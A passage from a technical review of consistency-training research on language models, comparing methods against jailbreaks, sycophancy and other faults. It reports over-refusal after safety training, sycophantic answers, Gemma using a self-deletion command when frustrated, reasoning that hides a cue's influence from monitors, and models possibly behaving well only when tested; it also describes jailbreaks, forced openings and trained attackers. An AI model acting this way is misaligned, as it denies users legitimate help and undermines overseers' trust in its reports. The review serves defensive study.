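The two methods also changed how Gemini refused harmful requests. After ACT, Gemini tended to explain its refusals more, and it more often played along with a role while withholding the harmful information. BCT trains on specific words, which may make the responses less varied. Training with both losses gave almost the same result as BCT alone: jailbreaks succeeded 6.6% of the time, and the model answered 75.7% of harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT gradient dominated the ACT one, since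 ACT worked best with a weight of only 0.0001.

The harmless prompts provide weaker evidence than the attacks. There were 191 of them, compared with 3,108 jailbreak prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals for Gemini overlap (66.5% to 83.8% for BCT and 81.8% to 94.2% for ACT). A prompted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. On a sample weighted towards hard cases, its judgments matched the researchers' 91% of the time for harmful compliance but only 79% of the time for refusals of harmless requests. It did not rate the quality of the answers.

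### Does fresh data matter?

Irpan and colleagues argue that stored training responses become outdated in two ways. In specification staleness, the developer changes the guidelines, for example on how blunt a refusal should be, but the stored responses still train the model to follow the old guidelines. In capability staleness, responses from a weaker model make a stronger one less capable. BCT avoids both by generating its targets with the current model just before training. It avoids specification staleness by design, provided the model already follows the new guidelines on clean prompts, but the researchers say their experiments don't capture this advantage.

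The evidence on capability staleness is mixed. In the sycophancy experiments, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5's responses cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. But GPT-3.5 was a much older model from another company, so its responses probably differed in style as well as quality.

The result for Gemma 2 2B suggests that responses that don't suit a model can harm it even when they come from a model that is no weaker. Training on GPT-3.5's responses lowered Gemma's accuracy from 61% to 52.8%. In tests by Chua and colleagues, GPT-3.5 itself answered about 68% of a sample of MMLU questions correctly, though the two tests may not be strictly comparable.

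In the jailbreak experiments, older responses, taken from the previous generation of the same model family, sometimes worked better than fresh ones. On Gemma 3 4B, training on older responses reduced the average attack success rate to 11.3%, compared with 27.0% for BCT, but the model also answered fewer harmless prompts. On Gemini, BCT blocked more attacks, while the model trained on older responses answered more harmless prompts. MMLU accuracy after jailbreak training was higher with fresh responses on all three models tested, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Using the current model's responses is therefore a sensible default, but slightly older ones don't appear to do much harm.

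### Why BCT can cause over-refusal

After BCT, Gemini answered 75.5% of harmless prompts, down from 93.8%. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to how they chose among training runs. They ranked the runs by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation sets, and some of the BCT runs they didn't choose refused less often but had smaller safety gains. DPO on Gemini led to a similar drop, as did training Gemma 3 27B on the older model's responses.

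The training data may offer a further explanation, though the experiments did not test it. The filter keeps only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt, so every target is a refusal, and a model that refuses everything satisfies the loss. Suppose a model starts every response with the same refusing word with 99% probability. If the stored refusals also start with that word, the model's loss on it is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. A single harmless prompt with a helpful stored response would reveal the problem, because the model would give the first word of that response a probability of at most 1%, for a loss of at least 4.6, but the jailbreak data contained no such prompts.

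None of the models refused everything. They started out helpful, and a short fine-tuning run on about a thousand pairs doesn't undo that. The results are consistent with a narrower shortcut, which is to refuse whenever a prompt resembles a jailbreak. On Gemini, BCT reduced the share of prompts answered by 25 points on WildJailbreak, whose harmless prompts imitate the style of jailbreaks, and by 12 points on XSTest. The drop was also larger on WildJailbreak for all four Gemma models, but for three of them the difference was only a few points, which is too small to mean much with such small test sets.

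The same reasoning may explain why ACT had less effect on harmless prompts. Its training prompts were also all harmful, but the model could not achieve a low loss just by refusing everything, because it had to reproduce a particular internal state for each prompt.

Irpan and colleagues propose the standard remedy for over-refusal, which is to mix in prompts that look harmful but aren't, with helpful answers as targets. They left such data out to compare the methods in isolation, but expect an appropriate mixture to address the problem. If the model is using the jailbreak wrapper as a cue to refuse, the mixture should include harmless requests inside the same role-plays and long lists that wrap the harmful ones. The wrapper would then no longer predict a refusal, and the model would have to base its response on the request.

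## Training on fresh responses instead of stored ones

BCT trains the student on responses that the starting model wrote before training began. Han and colleagues argue that the student tends to memorize the surface form of these stored responses, such as their opening words and layout, instead of learning to ignore the wrapper. Irpan and colleagues generated the responses with the current model to keep them up to date, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the student can still memorize recent responses.

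Stored responses also cover few of the situations that arise when a model generates text. A language model chooses each token based on the tokens it has already written, but BCT trains it only to continue the stored text. If the stored response begins "I can't help", but a new wrapper gets the model to begin "Sure, here is", nothing in the training data shows what should come next. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) proves that two models can have the same loss on stored responses even if one always returns to a refusal after such an opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after each opening can vary independently. Real networks share weights across all openings, so the result shows that the loss permits either behaviour but doesn't predict what a trained model will do.

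### How on-policy consistency training works

On-policy consistency training (OPCT) trains the student on text that it has just written itself, which is what "on-policy" means. Each step goes as follows:

1. The student writes between one and eight responses to the wrapped prompt, depending on the experiment.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the clean prompt followed by the student's response. It writes nothing, but gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
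3. For each token, the method computes the log of the student's probability divided by the teacher's.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive result less likely and tokens with a negative result more likely. The updated student then writes new responses.

The loss is

L = average over the student's responses y of Σ log [p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) / q(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)]

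where p is the student and q is the teacher. This is the reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), in which the student's own probabilities supply the weights.

Suppose a user asks for 2+2 and adds that they like 5. The student gives "5" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.4. The teacher, whose prompt omits the remark, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the student writes "5", the term is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.79. If it writes "4", the term is log(0.4/0.9), or about −0.81. The average is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.75, and training lowers it by shifting probability from "5" to "4". BCT would do much the same for a one-token answer. The methods differ more on longer responses, because OPCT gives feedback on whatever the student wrote, including a bad opening.

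At every step, FixMatch recomputes the target, while OPCT generates new text to score. FixMatch gets its pseudo-labels from the current network, so a mistake the network has learned can become a label. OPCT avoids this feedback loop because its teacher always gives the same probabilities for the same prompt and text. A classifier has no counterpart to OPCT's fresh responses because it makes a single prediction rather than a series of choices that each depend on the earlier ones.

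### Sycophancy

Han and colleagues tested OPCT on three tasks, with three models for each. For sycophancy, they trained on 14,222 prompts in which a user favours a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and tested on 6,000 prompts built from 2,000 other questions. The first number in the table is how often the model gave the user's wrong answer. The second is how many percentage points more often it gave that answer with the user's suggestion than without it.

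| Model | Before training | Stored responses (BCT) | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 / 10.3 | 12.9 / 6.6 | 8.6 / 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 6.6 | 8.9 / 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 3.3 | 6.7 / 1.2 |

On average, the sycophancy rate was 15.4% before training, 11.2% with stored responses and 8.1% with OPCT. These averages understate the relative difference between the methods, because every rate includes about 5 or 6 points of ordinary mistakes that the model makes without any suggestion. The effect of the suggestion fell from 9.7 points to 5.5 with stored responses and 2.4 with OPCT. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed. The test cues were the same kind as the training cues, so the results don't show whether OPCT helps with other kinds, such as "Are you sure?"

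One prompt paired a question about what raises the risk of lung cancer with a wrong answer attributed to a leading expert. After training on stored responses, Qwen3-8B recalled the relevant medical trial and identified the right answer, but still chose the wrong one. After OPCT, it cited the same trial and gave the right answer.

OPCT may share one of BCT's drawbacks. Imran and colleagues found that models mentioned an influential cue less often after BCT. The prompt given to OPCT's teacher also omits the cue, so the teacher will tend to give a low probability to any sentence that mentions it, and training then discourages such sentences. A model can still mention the cue after OPCT. In another published example, gpt-oss-20b noted after OPCT that the user wanted a defence of a wrong answer, and declined to give one.

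### Attackers trained against the defended model

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and held out 100 of them for testing. They first tested the models on a fixed set of jailbreaks. They then trained a separate attacker, a 7-billion-parameter language model, against each model. Each attacker practised on 15 of the held-out requests, revising its attempts after seeing the target's replies and their scores. In the final test, it had eight sessions of five attempts for each of 83 other requests, and one success per request was enough to count. Each cell gives the attack success rate, in percent, for the fixed jailbreaks and then for the trained attacker.

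| Model | Before training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 / 95 | 0.0 / 16.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 / 100 | 4.1 / 12.0 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 / 94 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 |

The two methods perform almost equally against the fixed jailbreaks but differ clearly against the trained attacker on both Qwen models. The paper reports the size of this gap inconsistently. In the abstract, models trained on stored responses resist 87% of the time, an attack success rate of 13%. The results section gives their average attack success rate as 5%, with roughly 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models. The appendix figures used here average 9.6%, which matches neither. OPCT has the lower attack success rate in all three versions. The appendix also gives confidence intervals, which don't overlap on either Qwen model, though they come close on Qwen3-8B (6.7% to 20.8% for BCT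 and 0.2% to 6.5% for OPCT).

A success rate near zero also depends on the attacker. The attacker learned through GRPO, which gives no training signal when every attempt at a request earns the same reward, such as when the model refuses them all. A larger attacker, or one that starts with better attacks, might succeed more often.

### Capability losses

Both methods made some models worse at unrelated tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent on three benchmarks after jailbreak training. GPQA-Diamond tests science, MATH-500 tests mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a required format.

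| Model | Test | Before training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
| | MATH-500 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| | IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| | IFEval | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |
| | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |
| | IFEval | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

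BCT left gpt-oss-20b almost unusable. The model scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would score about 25%, which suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers rather than lost its scientific knowledge. Its perfect record against the trained attacker is therefore weaker evidence of robustness, since a model that can hardly answer anything can't give a convincing harmful answer either. Han and colleagues also report that the BCT version refused far more harmless requests than the OPCT version did.

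OPCT did much better on gpt-oss-20b, but it still caused capability losses. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500, and the MATH-500 loss was nearly as large as with BCT.

The training settings may explain part of BCT's poor results. Han and colleagues ran BCT for five to nine passes through the same stored responses, while Irpan and colleagues used each prompt-response pair once. In the jailbreak experiments, BCT's learning rate was also ten times OPCT's. For Qwen3-4B, OPCT trained on 144 different responses per prompt (eight new ones in each of 18 passes), while BCT trained on one. Repeating a single response many times at a high learning rate makes memorization more likely, so BCT with fewer passes, a lower learning rate and several stored responses per prompt would have been a stronger baseline.

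Another possible cause is the format of the stored text. In the sycophancy experiments, some stored responses from gpt-oss-20b had lost the markers that separate reasoning from the final answer. Training on them taught the model to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed. When Han and colleagues retrained the model without those examples, BCT still lowered its scores on the three capability tests by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT lowered them by at most about 7.

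### Teaching a model to volunteer a warning

In the safety-awareness task, the teacher sees more than the student instead of less. A user might ask for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's prompt also includes a warning that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and an instruction to give a helpful answer that includes the warning. The student sees only the question, and training pushes it to respond as if it had seen the warning too.

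The training prompts covered 54 safety facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity. The test used 50 other facts, about animals, children and the outdoors, so a model could not pass by memorizing the warnings and had to learn to apply safety knowledge it already had. Each of nine thresholds sets the minimum fraction of prompts the model must answer safely for a fact to count. The score is the share of facts that count, averaged over the thresholds. A fact with 95% safe responses counts at only five of the nine thresholds, so occasional unsafe responses can lower the score substantially.

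OPCT scored higher than training on stored responses for two of the three models and about the same for the third. This comparison is fairer than the one for jailbreaks because both methods made one pass through the prompts and the stored-response version had three responses per prompt. However, the scoring counts refusals as safe, and in the cherry tomato example the OPCT model declined to give a recipe even though the teacher's instructions said not to refuse. On related harmless questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after OPCT, while the other two models did at least as well as before. That test was lenient because it counted only one-sentence refusals as failures.

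### Costs and limits

Writing and scoring new responses is slow. Training the three sycophancy models took about 48 hours in total with OPCT and about 2.5 hours with stored responses. The capability tests do not cover programming, long documents or conversation quality. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with preference training, such as DPO, or with reinforcement learning from safety rewards, so their results support OPCT only over other kinds of consistency training.

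OPCT also can't teach behaviour that the teacher doesn't show. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how much this matters with a teacher that sees an added safety instruction. The instructions they tested changed the teacher's response from unsafe to safe on 9% to 78% of all harmful requests. On each of three models, the more often the instruction worked on the teacher, the less harmful the student was after training.

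A teacher that would refuse a clean prompt may still give poor guidance when it has to continue a bad opening it didn't write. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's continuations of an opening is K, the two models' chances of ending in a refusal differ by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points when K = 0.02. But if the teacher rarely refuses after a bad opening, matching it closely only makes the student equally unreliable. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's signal collapses late in responses that began unsafely. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* found substantial noise in teachers' scores more generally, because a teacher is judging text it would not have written.

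### Later and parallel tests

Akhondzadeh and colleagues came closest to repeating the jailbreak experiment. Their teacher is also given the clean prompt and scores the student's responses to the attacked prompt, but they replace the teacher with the latest student after each round of training and search for new attacks every round. They train only on responses judged harmful and on ordinary harmless prompts, where the student should stay close to the teacher. The share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded fell from 100% to 14% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 100% to 8% on Llama-3-8B.

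The training also caused severe over-refusal. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell from 84% to 31% on Qwen and from 80% to 44% on Llama, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. Fresh responses therefore don't prevent over-refusal, and multiple-choice tests can fail to detect it.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also compared fresh and stored responses in one round of training on Llama. The model trained on fresh responses answered 76% of the XSTest prompts, and the one trained on stored responses answered 40%. Without harmless prompts in the training data, the figures were 0% and 1%, so including such prompts mattered more than the choice of method. The two models also differed in how well they resisted attacks, so the researchers don't claim that fresh responses are better.

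Their work provides more direct evidence of memorization. They measured how training changed the probability of various refusals to harmful requests. One round on stored responses multiplied the probability of Llama's own most frequent refusals by an average of about 1.9 per token, and that of generic refusals in other words by about 0.6. Seven rounds on fresh responses made both kinds slightly more likely. The first model had learned particular sentences, while the second had become more inclined to refuse in general. The two models had different training settings, and each result comes from a single run.

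Fu and colleagues compared training on fresh and stored responses in five reasoning models, using prompts from the same source. Fresh responses gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. The advantage was largest on small models, at 8.9 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it persisted under jailbreaks that adapted to the model. The researchers suggest that fresh responses work better because a model chooses early in its response whether to refuse or comply. The safety instruction changed the teacher's predictions most within the first ten tokens, whereas training on stored text gives every token equal weight.

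The method with fresh responses also used an instruction chosen for its effect on the teacher and matched the teacher's full predictions instead of single tokens, so the fresh responses may not account for the whole gain. *RAISED* (2026), which trains AI agents to ignore instructions planted in the data they read, shows that matching probabilities does not require fresh responses. It keeps stored responses but records the frozen model's probabilities for the likeliest tokens at each position, and trains the student to match them. Comparing BCT, this intermediate method and OPCT on the same data would show how much the fresh responses contribute.

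Some evidence comes from rate matching, a reinforcement learning method by Imran and colleagues that also trains on newly sampled answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared it with BCT and two methods that match a model's internal states, using the same training prompts for all four. Rate matching generalised best to five kinds of cue that were absent from training. On Gemma 2 2B, much of its advantage came from a tendency to answer D, which makes a model look resistant to any cue that favours another letter. On Llama 3.1 8B, it kept a clear lead after a correction for such tendencies, while BCT barely reduced the effect of the new cues. Its lead may come as much from leaving the wording of answers free as from the fresh samples.

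## Which prompts to pair, and effects on other behaviours

BCT, ACT and OPCT all depend on first judging that two prompts should get the same response, which is the validity requirement from Unsupervised Data Augmentation. This is easy to judge when a user asks for 2+2 and adds that they like 5, but harder when the added text is an instruction from the developer or twenty complaints about an answer.

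### Four more kinds of pair

Gautam and colleagues applied consistency training to four problems besides sycophancy and jailbreaks.

| Problem | Clean prompt | Wrapped prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted persona | A question | The question with up to 32 harmless facts about a person |
| Forced opening | A harmful request | The request, plus compliant first words already written into the model's response |
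| Frustration | A task | The task, followed by repeated attempts and rejections |
| Training-time trigger | A question | The question with a system prompt that accompanied harmful training data |

They also added two methods that, like ACT, match internal states. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the attention weights, which determine how much information each token draws from each earlier one. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the activations inside the MLPs, the small networks that process each token separately after each layer's attention step.

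Matching internal states reduced sycophancy much more than matching outputs did. Averaged over five models, the effect of a misleading cue on held-out prompts fell to 2% of its original size with AttCT, 4% with ACT, 19% with MLPCT and 78% with BCT, which matches outputs. On ClearHarm, AttCT reduced the attack success rate from 35% to 27%, while it was 36% with BCT. BCT did far better against jailbreaks in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, so its weak results here may reflect the training data or settings.

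The ranking of the methods reversed on the new problems. With 32 facts about a harmful figure in the prompt, Gemma 2 27B identified itself as that figure 93% of the time. BCT, trained only on facts about Hitler, reduced this rate to zero for all 44 people tested. MLPCT did too, but it also lowered the safety rating of answers to prompts containing facts about harmless people, from 90 to 60 out of 100. AttCT and ACT only roughly halved the rate. BCT's perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because the four test questions were among the 19 used in training.

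Forced openings exploit a model's tendency to continue a response that has already begun. They raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 on Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced both increases to zero. AttCT barely helped on Llama and didn't help on Gemma, and with ACT, Gemma's increase grew to 80 points. An opening comes after the prompt and can't change the prompt's activations, so the internal methods, AttCT and ACT, had nothing to correct. BCT trains the predictions made during the opening, although its loss here also included some ordinary refusal examples. A model that refused everything would also score zero on this measure, and the steady MMLU score that Gautam and colleagues report can't rule that out.

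The frustration problem comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), which found that Gemma models produce text resembling distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues extended the conversations to 20 turns and gave Gemma 3 27B a command for deleting itself. By the last turn, a judge model rated 62% of responses to general requests and 89% of responses to math puzzles as clearly frustrated. The model had used the command in 42% of the conversations about general requests and 47% of those about puzzles. BCT cut frustrated responses to zero and self-deletion to 2% or less. With the internal methods, frustration rose to between 85% and 90% on general requests and stayed between 87% and 95% on the puzzles.

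Gautam and colleagues explain that the clean prompt contains only the task, so nothing in it corresponds to the failed attempts and rejections. Frustration also builds up over the conversation instead of coming from one added phrase. BCT needs only a calm response as its target. The original model produced this response from the task alone, and another model sometimes rewrote it to fit the tone.

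These pairs preserve the right tone, but they can also preserve a wrong answer. In the experiment, the rejections came whether or not the model was correct. A real user's rejection is often evidence of a mistake, and a good response would then be a calm second attempt rather than a repeat of the first answer.

Preference training is an alternative to consistency training. In *Gemma Needs Help*, preference training on 280 pairs of responses cut highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. The paper's blog version warns that in more capable models, such training may suppress expressions of frustration without changing whatever causes them. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026) tried and failed to provoke similar responses from a newer Gemma.

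The last problem is a side effect of inoculation prompting, another safety technique. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice, such as reckless tips about extreme sports, can make it behave badly in general. To prevent this, inoculation prompting adds a system prompt describing the bad trait during fine-tuning, so that the model associates the trait with that prompt and behaves well without it. When Gautam and Shah put the prompt back after fine-tuning, in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, between 29% and 40% of the answers from three models were misaligned. One pass of BCT on about 200 of each model's own clean responses reduced this to near zero. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the sports prompt then produced at most 3% misaligned answers.

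Here the added text is an instruction, and BCT trains the model to act as if it weren't there. A commenter on the write-up worried that a model might learn to ignore system instructions regardless of their content. According to the reply, it might indeed ignore instructions to give harmful advice, which many developers would welcome. But a developer can legitimately use a system prompt to request blunt or one-sided answers, and a model that ignored it would be less useful.

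Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend matching internal states when every position in the wrapped prompt has a clean counterpart, and matching outputs when the fault develops over a response or conversation. The results for forced openings and frustration fit this rule well. The persona results fit less well, because the facts are an ordinary wrapper around a shared question, yet BCT, which matches outputs, still did best.

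### Transfer from one problem to another

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training on one problem affects the others. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 27B, with the paper's column labels. Lower is better in every column. The sycophancy column is meant to show the effect of a misleading cue relative to the untrained model. Frustration is an average score from 0 to 10. The last column is the extra compliance caused by forced openings, measured on a different set of requests from the one above.

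| Training | Sycophancy ratio | ClearHarm attack success | Frustration | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The proposed explanation is that training transfers well when two problems need the same correction and does harm when they need opposite ones. Jailbreaks and leading questions both pressure the model with confident but misleading context, and jailbreak training cut the sycophancy ratio from 1.00 to 0.42. Frustration training teaches the model to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request, and attack success on ClearHarm rose from 0.49 to 0.87 after this training.

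The explanation is plausible, but both figures are doubtful. The paper's appendix reports the same 0.49 and 0.87 as the share of harmful requests that the model *refused*, which would make the change a large improvement. Shah also reports that refusals rose from 49% to 87% in *Gemma Gets Help*, a separate account of the experiment. The appendix is probably right, since it gives refusal rates for five differently trained models and discusses them at length. If so, the transfer in the main example of harmful transfer was helpful.

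The sycophancy column has a different problem, because its 0.04 appears to be a raw effect rather than a ratio. It matches the raw effect of the cue reported elsewhere in the paper (0.039), but the untrained model's raw effect was 0.267, so the ratio should be about 0.15. If 0.42 is also a raw effect, jailbreak training made the model more sycophantic, since 0.42 is higher than 0.267. Jailbreak training also raised ClearHarm attack success from 0.49 to 0.51, so any gain on sycophancy is hard to attribute to better jailbreak resistance.

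Other results give the explanation some support. After frustration training, an argument for a wrong answer swayed the model 14.4 percentage points more than before, a figure Shah also reports. A model that has learned to respond politely to empty rejections may also accept a misleading argument. The evidence from the persona test is less clear. In the paper, frustration training lowered the average safety rating from 77.8 to 48.0 when the facts came after the question, but Shah found no significant change. Ordinary instruction training also lowered the rating, to 67.8.

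The rise in frustration from 4.50 to 5.91 after sycophancy training may be due more to the training method than to the behaviour it targeted. MLPCT raised the score to 5.87 even when Gautam and colleagues applied it to frustration.

### Pairs that need different answers

Up to this point, the goal has been invariance, meaning that a change g to the input x leaves the output f unchanged:

f(g(x)) = f(x)

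Pres and colleagues contrast this with equivariance, in which changing the input should change the output in a corresponding way:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

If g flips a photograph of an arrow, for example, g′ should change "left" to "right". If g changes "What is 2+2?" to "What is 2+3?", g′ should add one to the answer. A model that gave the same answer to both questions would be invariant, but it would get at least one of them wrong.

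Pres and colleagues express both kinds of constraint as a rule that whenever the inputs stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S. A group of responses scores 0 if it follows the rule and −1 if it breaks it. For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different preferences, and S holds when the responses have the same meaning.

The relation that should hold between a model's answers to paired prompts can be hard to state correctly. For factual consistency, Pres and colleagues propose that contradictory statements should get contradictory verdicts. This works if one of the statements is true. But "Milan is the capital of Italy" and "Naples is the capital of Italy" contradict each other and are both false, so the rule would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both. The rule should penalize a model only when it calls both statements true.

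### Even treatment of opposing political topics

Political topics call for a looser relation between the paired responses. A critique of Islam and a critique of Christianity should contain different facts, but a fair model would be equally frank in both. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave both requests to GPT-5.5. It listed ten ways Christianity had caused harm, but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and criticized particular laws and movements instead. Either response might seem reasonable on its own.

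To measure such differences, they paired 50 topics, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue that each was good, bad, right or wrong. Five wordings of each request gave 1,000 pairs of prompts. For sentiment consistency, a judge model checks the two responses for uneven framing, such as caveats on only one side. Helpfulness consistency is the average helpfulness of the individual responses. Despite its name, it doesn't compare the two sides, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other can score the same as one that partly helps both.

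A model can score well on balance by hedging about everything, which makes it unhelpful, or on helpfulness by adopting whatever slant the prompt invites, which makes each response biased. Phan and colleagues argue that training on either measure alone pushes a model towards the corresponding shortcut, so they trained Qwen3-14B on both, using reinforcement learning and about 500 prompts for each measure.

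On prompts such as "Tell me how good X is", a judge rewarded direct and substantive help. On prompts like "Tell me about X", the judge placed the response on a scale between a left-slanted and a right-slanted example that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written in advance. The reward was highest at the midpoint. The method multiplied this reward by a helpfulness reward, so evasive answers scored low even when balanced.

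This is consistency training only in a loose sense, because the reward scores each response separately and never compares the model's responses to a pair of prompts. The two slanted examples serve the same purpose as the clean response in BCT.

The table gives both measures in percent. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest on both among the seven other models tested. GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training, judged the results.

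| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to be even-handed | 50.8 | 52.4 |

Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness made Claude more balanced but reduced its helpfulness by about the same amount. Training improved both balance and helpfulness. It also raised Qwen's score from 82% to 98% on a separate public test of whether a model treats paired requests from opposing sides alike.

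The training also affected behaviour on topics it didn't cover. Phan and colleagues used forced choices to estimate how many lives in one group the model treated as equal to a life in another. Across racial groups, the typical imbalance fell from a factor of about 38 to about 3. The model's policy preferences moved towards the center, from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Phan and colleagues aimed to change the model's framing rather than its opinions, and they point out that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus.

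Someone still has to decide which topics are counterparts. The list pairs Occupy Wall Street with the Tea Party and Michel Foucault with Jordan Peterson. Two subjects can play similar roles in political debate even though one has a worse record, and an accurate account would be less favorable to that one. Gemini's left-wing and right-wing examples also need to be equally slanted. If the left-wing one is subtler, the midpoint between them is not neutral, and the trained model inherits the error.

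### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

Rate matching, from Imran and colleagues, requires two prompts to agree in only one respect. The developer chooses a behaviour that a program can check, such as picking the answer that the user suggested. The model writes N responses to each prompt, and p is the share that show the behaviour. Each response to the wrapped prompt then gets the reward

−(p_wrapped − p_target) × (T − p_wrapped)

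where T is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Suppose the model picks a certain wrong answer in 40% of its responses when the user suggests it and in 5% otherwise. With 5% as the target, a response that picks the suggested answer gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. If the wrapped rate falls below 5%, the signs reverse. The training therefore discourages following the user but doesn't teach the model to avoid an answer because the user mentioned it.

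When there is no clean prompt, the target can be the model's average behaviour across prompts. Suppose a model refuses a request 10%, 20% and 60% of the time for three users who write in different styles, none of which is neutral. Training can pull all three rates towards their average of 30%. However, the average moves as the model changes, and the reward does not ensure that 30% is the right rate. Imran and colleagues describe an extra reward that holds the target rates near their starting values, but did not use it in their experiments, which all had a clean prompt.

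Because the reward ignores the written reasoning, rate matching mostly avoided BCT's tendency to hide a cue's influence. Neither model mentioned any of the five new cues significantly less often after training. GPT-OSS 20B did mention the training cue less often, possibly because mentioning a cue and following it tend to occur in the same responses, so penalising following also penalises mentioning. The measure of mentions is generous, since it counts any text that wouldn't make sense without the cue, including hints that a human monitor might miss.

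The method needs few questions but many responses. Imran and colleagues trained on 64 questions, with two prompts per question and 128 responses per prompt, or 16,384 responses in total. BCT used 2,048 questions with one stored response each, and had little effect with fewer than about 2,000 questions.

### Should developers train for consistency directly?

Pres and colleagues argue that training should compare a model's responses with each other. Standard training scores each response separately, so it can't detect faults that appear only when responses are compared. More data has not removed sycophancy or sensitivity to wording, and new text is running out. Pres and colleagues also argue that checking whether two responses agree is easier than writing the right response, so existing models can do much of the checking.

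One objection is that this only moves the difficulty from writing good responses to specifying good relations, as the rule about contradictory statements shows. Pres and colleagues accept this but consider specifying relations more tractable. They also acknowledge that strict constraints could make a model rigid where it should adapt. A more speculative concern is that a model trained to be consistent everywhere might develop a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They answer that a model that reliably describes its own behaviour should be easier to oversee.

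One position paper expresses the hope that training on some consistency relations will teach models to respect others, much as instruction training teaches models to follow new kinds of instructions. It reports no experiments, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The benefit of BCT carried over to some new cues but not to rewordings, and the benefit of Sadrieh's PPCL did not carry over to new phrasings.

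A model that learns to be consistent in general could also ignore cues that matter, because the same cue can be irrelevant to one request and relevant to another. Suppose a user mentions being a nurse. If they ask for 17 × 24, the answer should be the same as for anyone else. If they ask how to read a patient's heart trace, a good response can use clinical terms and skip the basics. Pres and colleagues want a model to respond the same way to users with different backgrounds only where the background doesn't matter to the task.

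If the training pairs attached "I'm a nurse" only to sums and trivia, a model could learn to ignore professions altogether, much as Tramèr's robust digit classifiers ignored changes that turned one digit into another. Including medical requests would help, but BCT's usual target would be wrong for them because the model writes it without seeing the remark. Those requests need a target written in response to the full prompt, and someone has to decide which requests need one.

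## When consistency training strengthens bad behaviour

BCT trains a model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it does to the clean one, so if the clean response is bad, training can spread the fault. The same risk applies to any method that takes its targets from the model being trained. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute measured this risk in models they had deliberately made faulty. ICML, a machine learning conference, lists the paper as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which suits the mixed results better.

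### Four faults and seven methods

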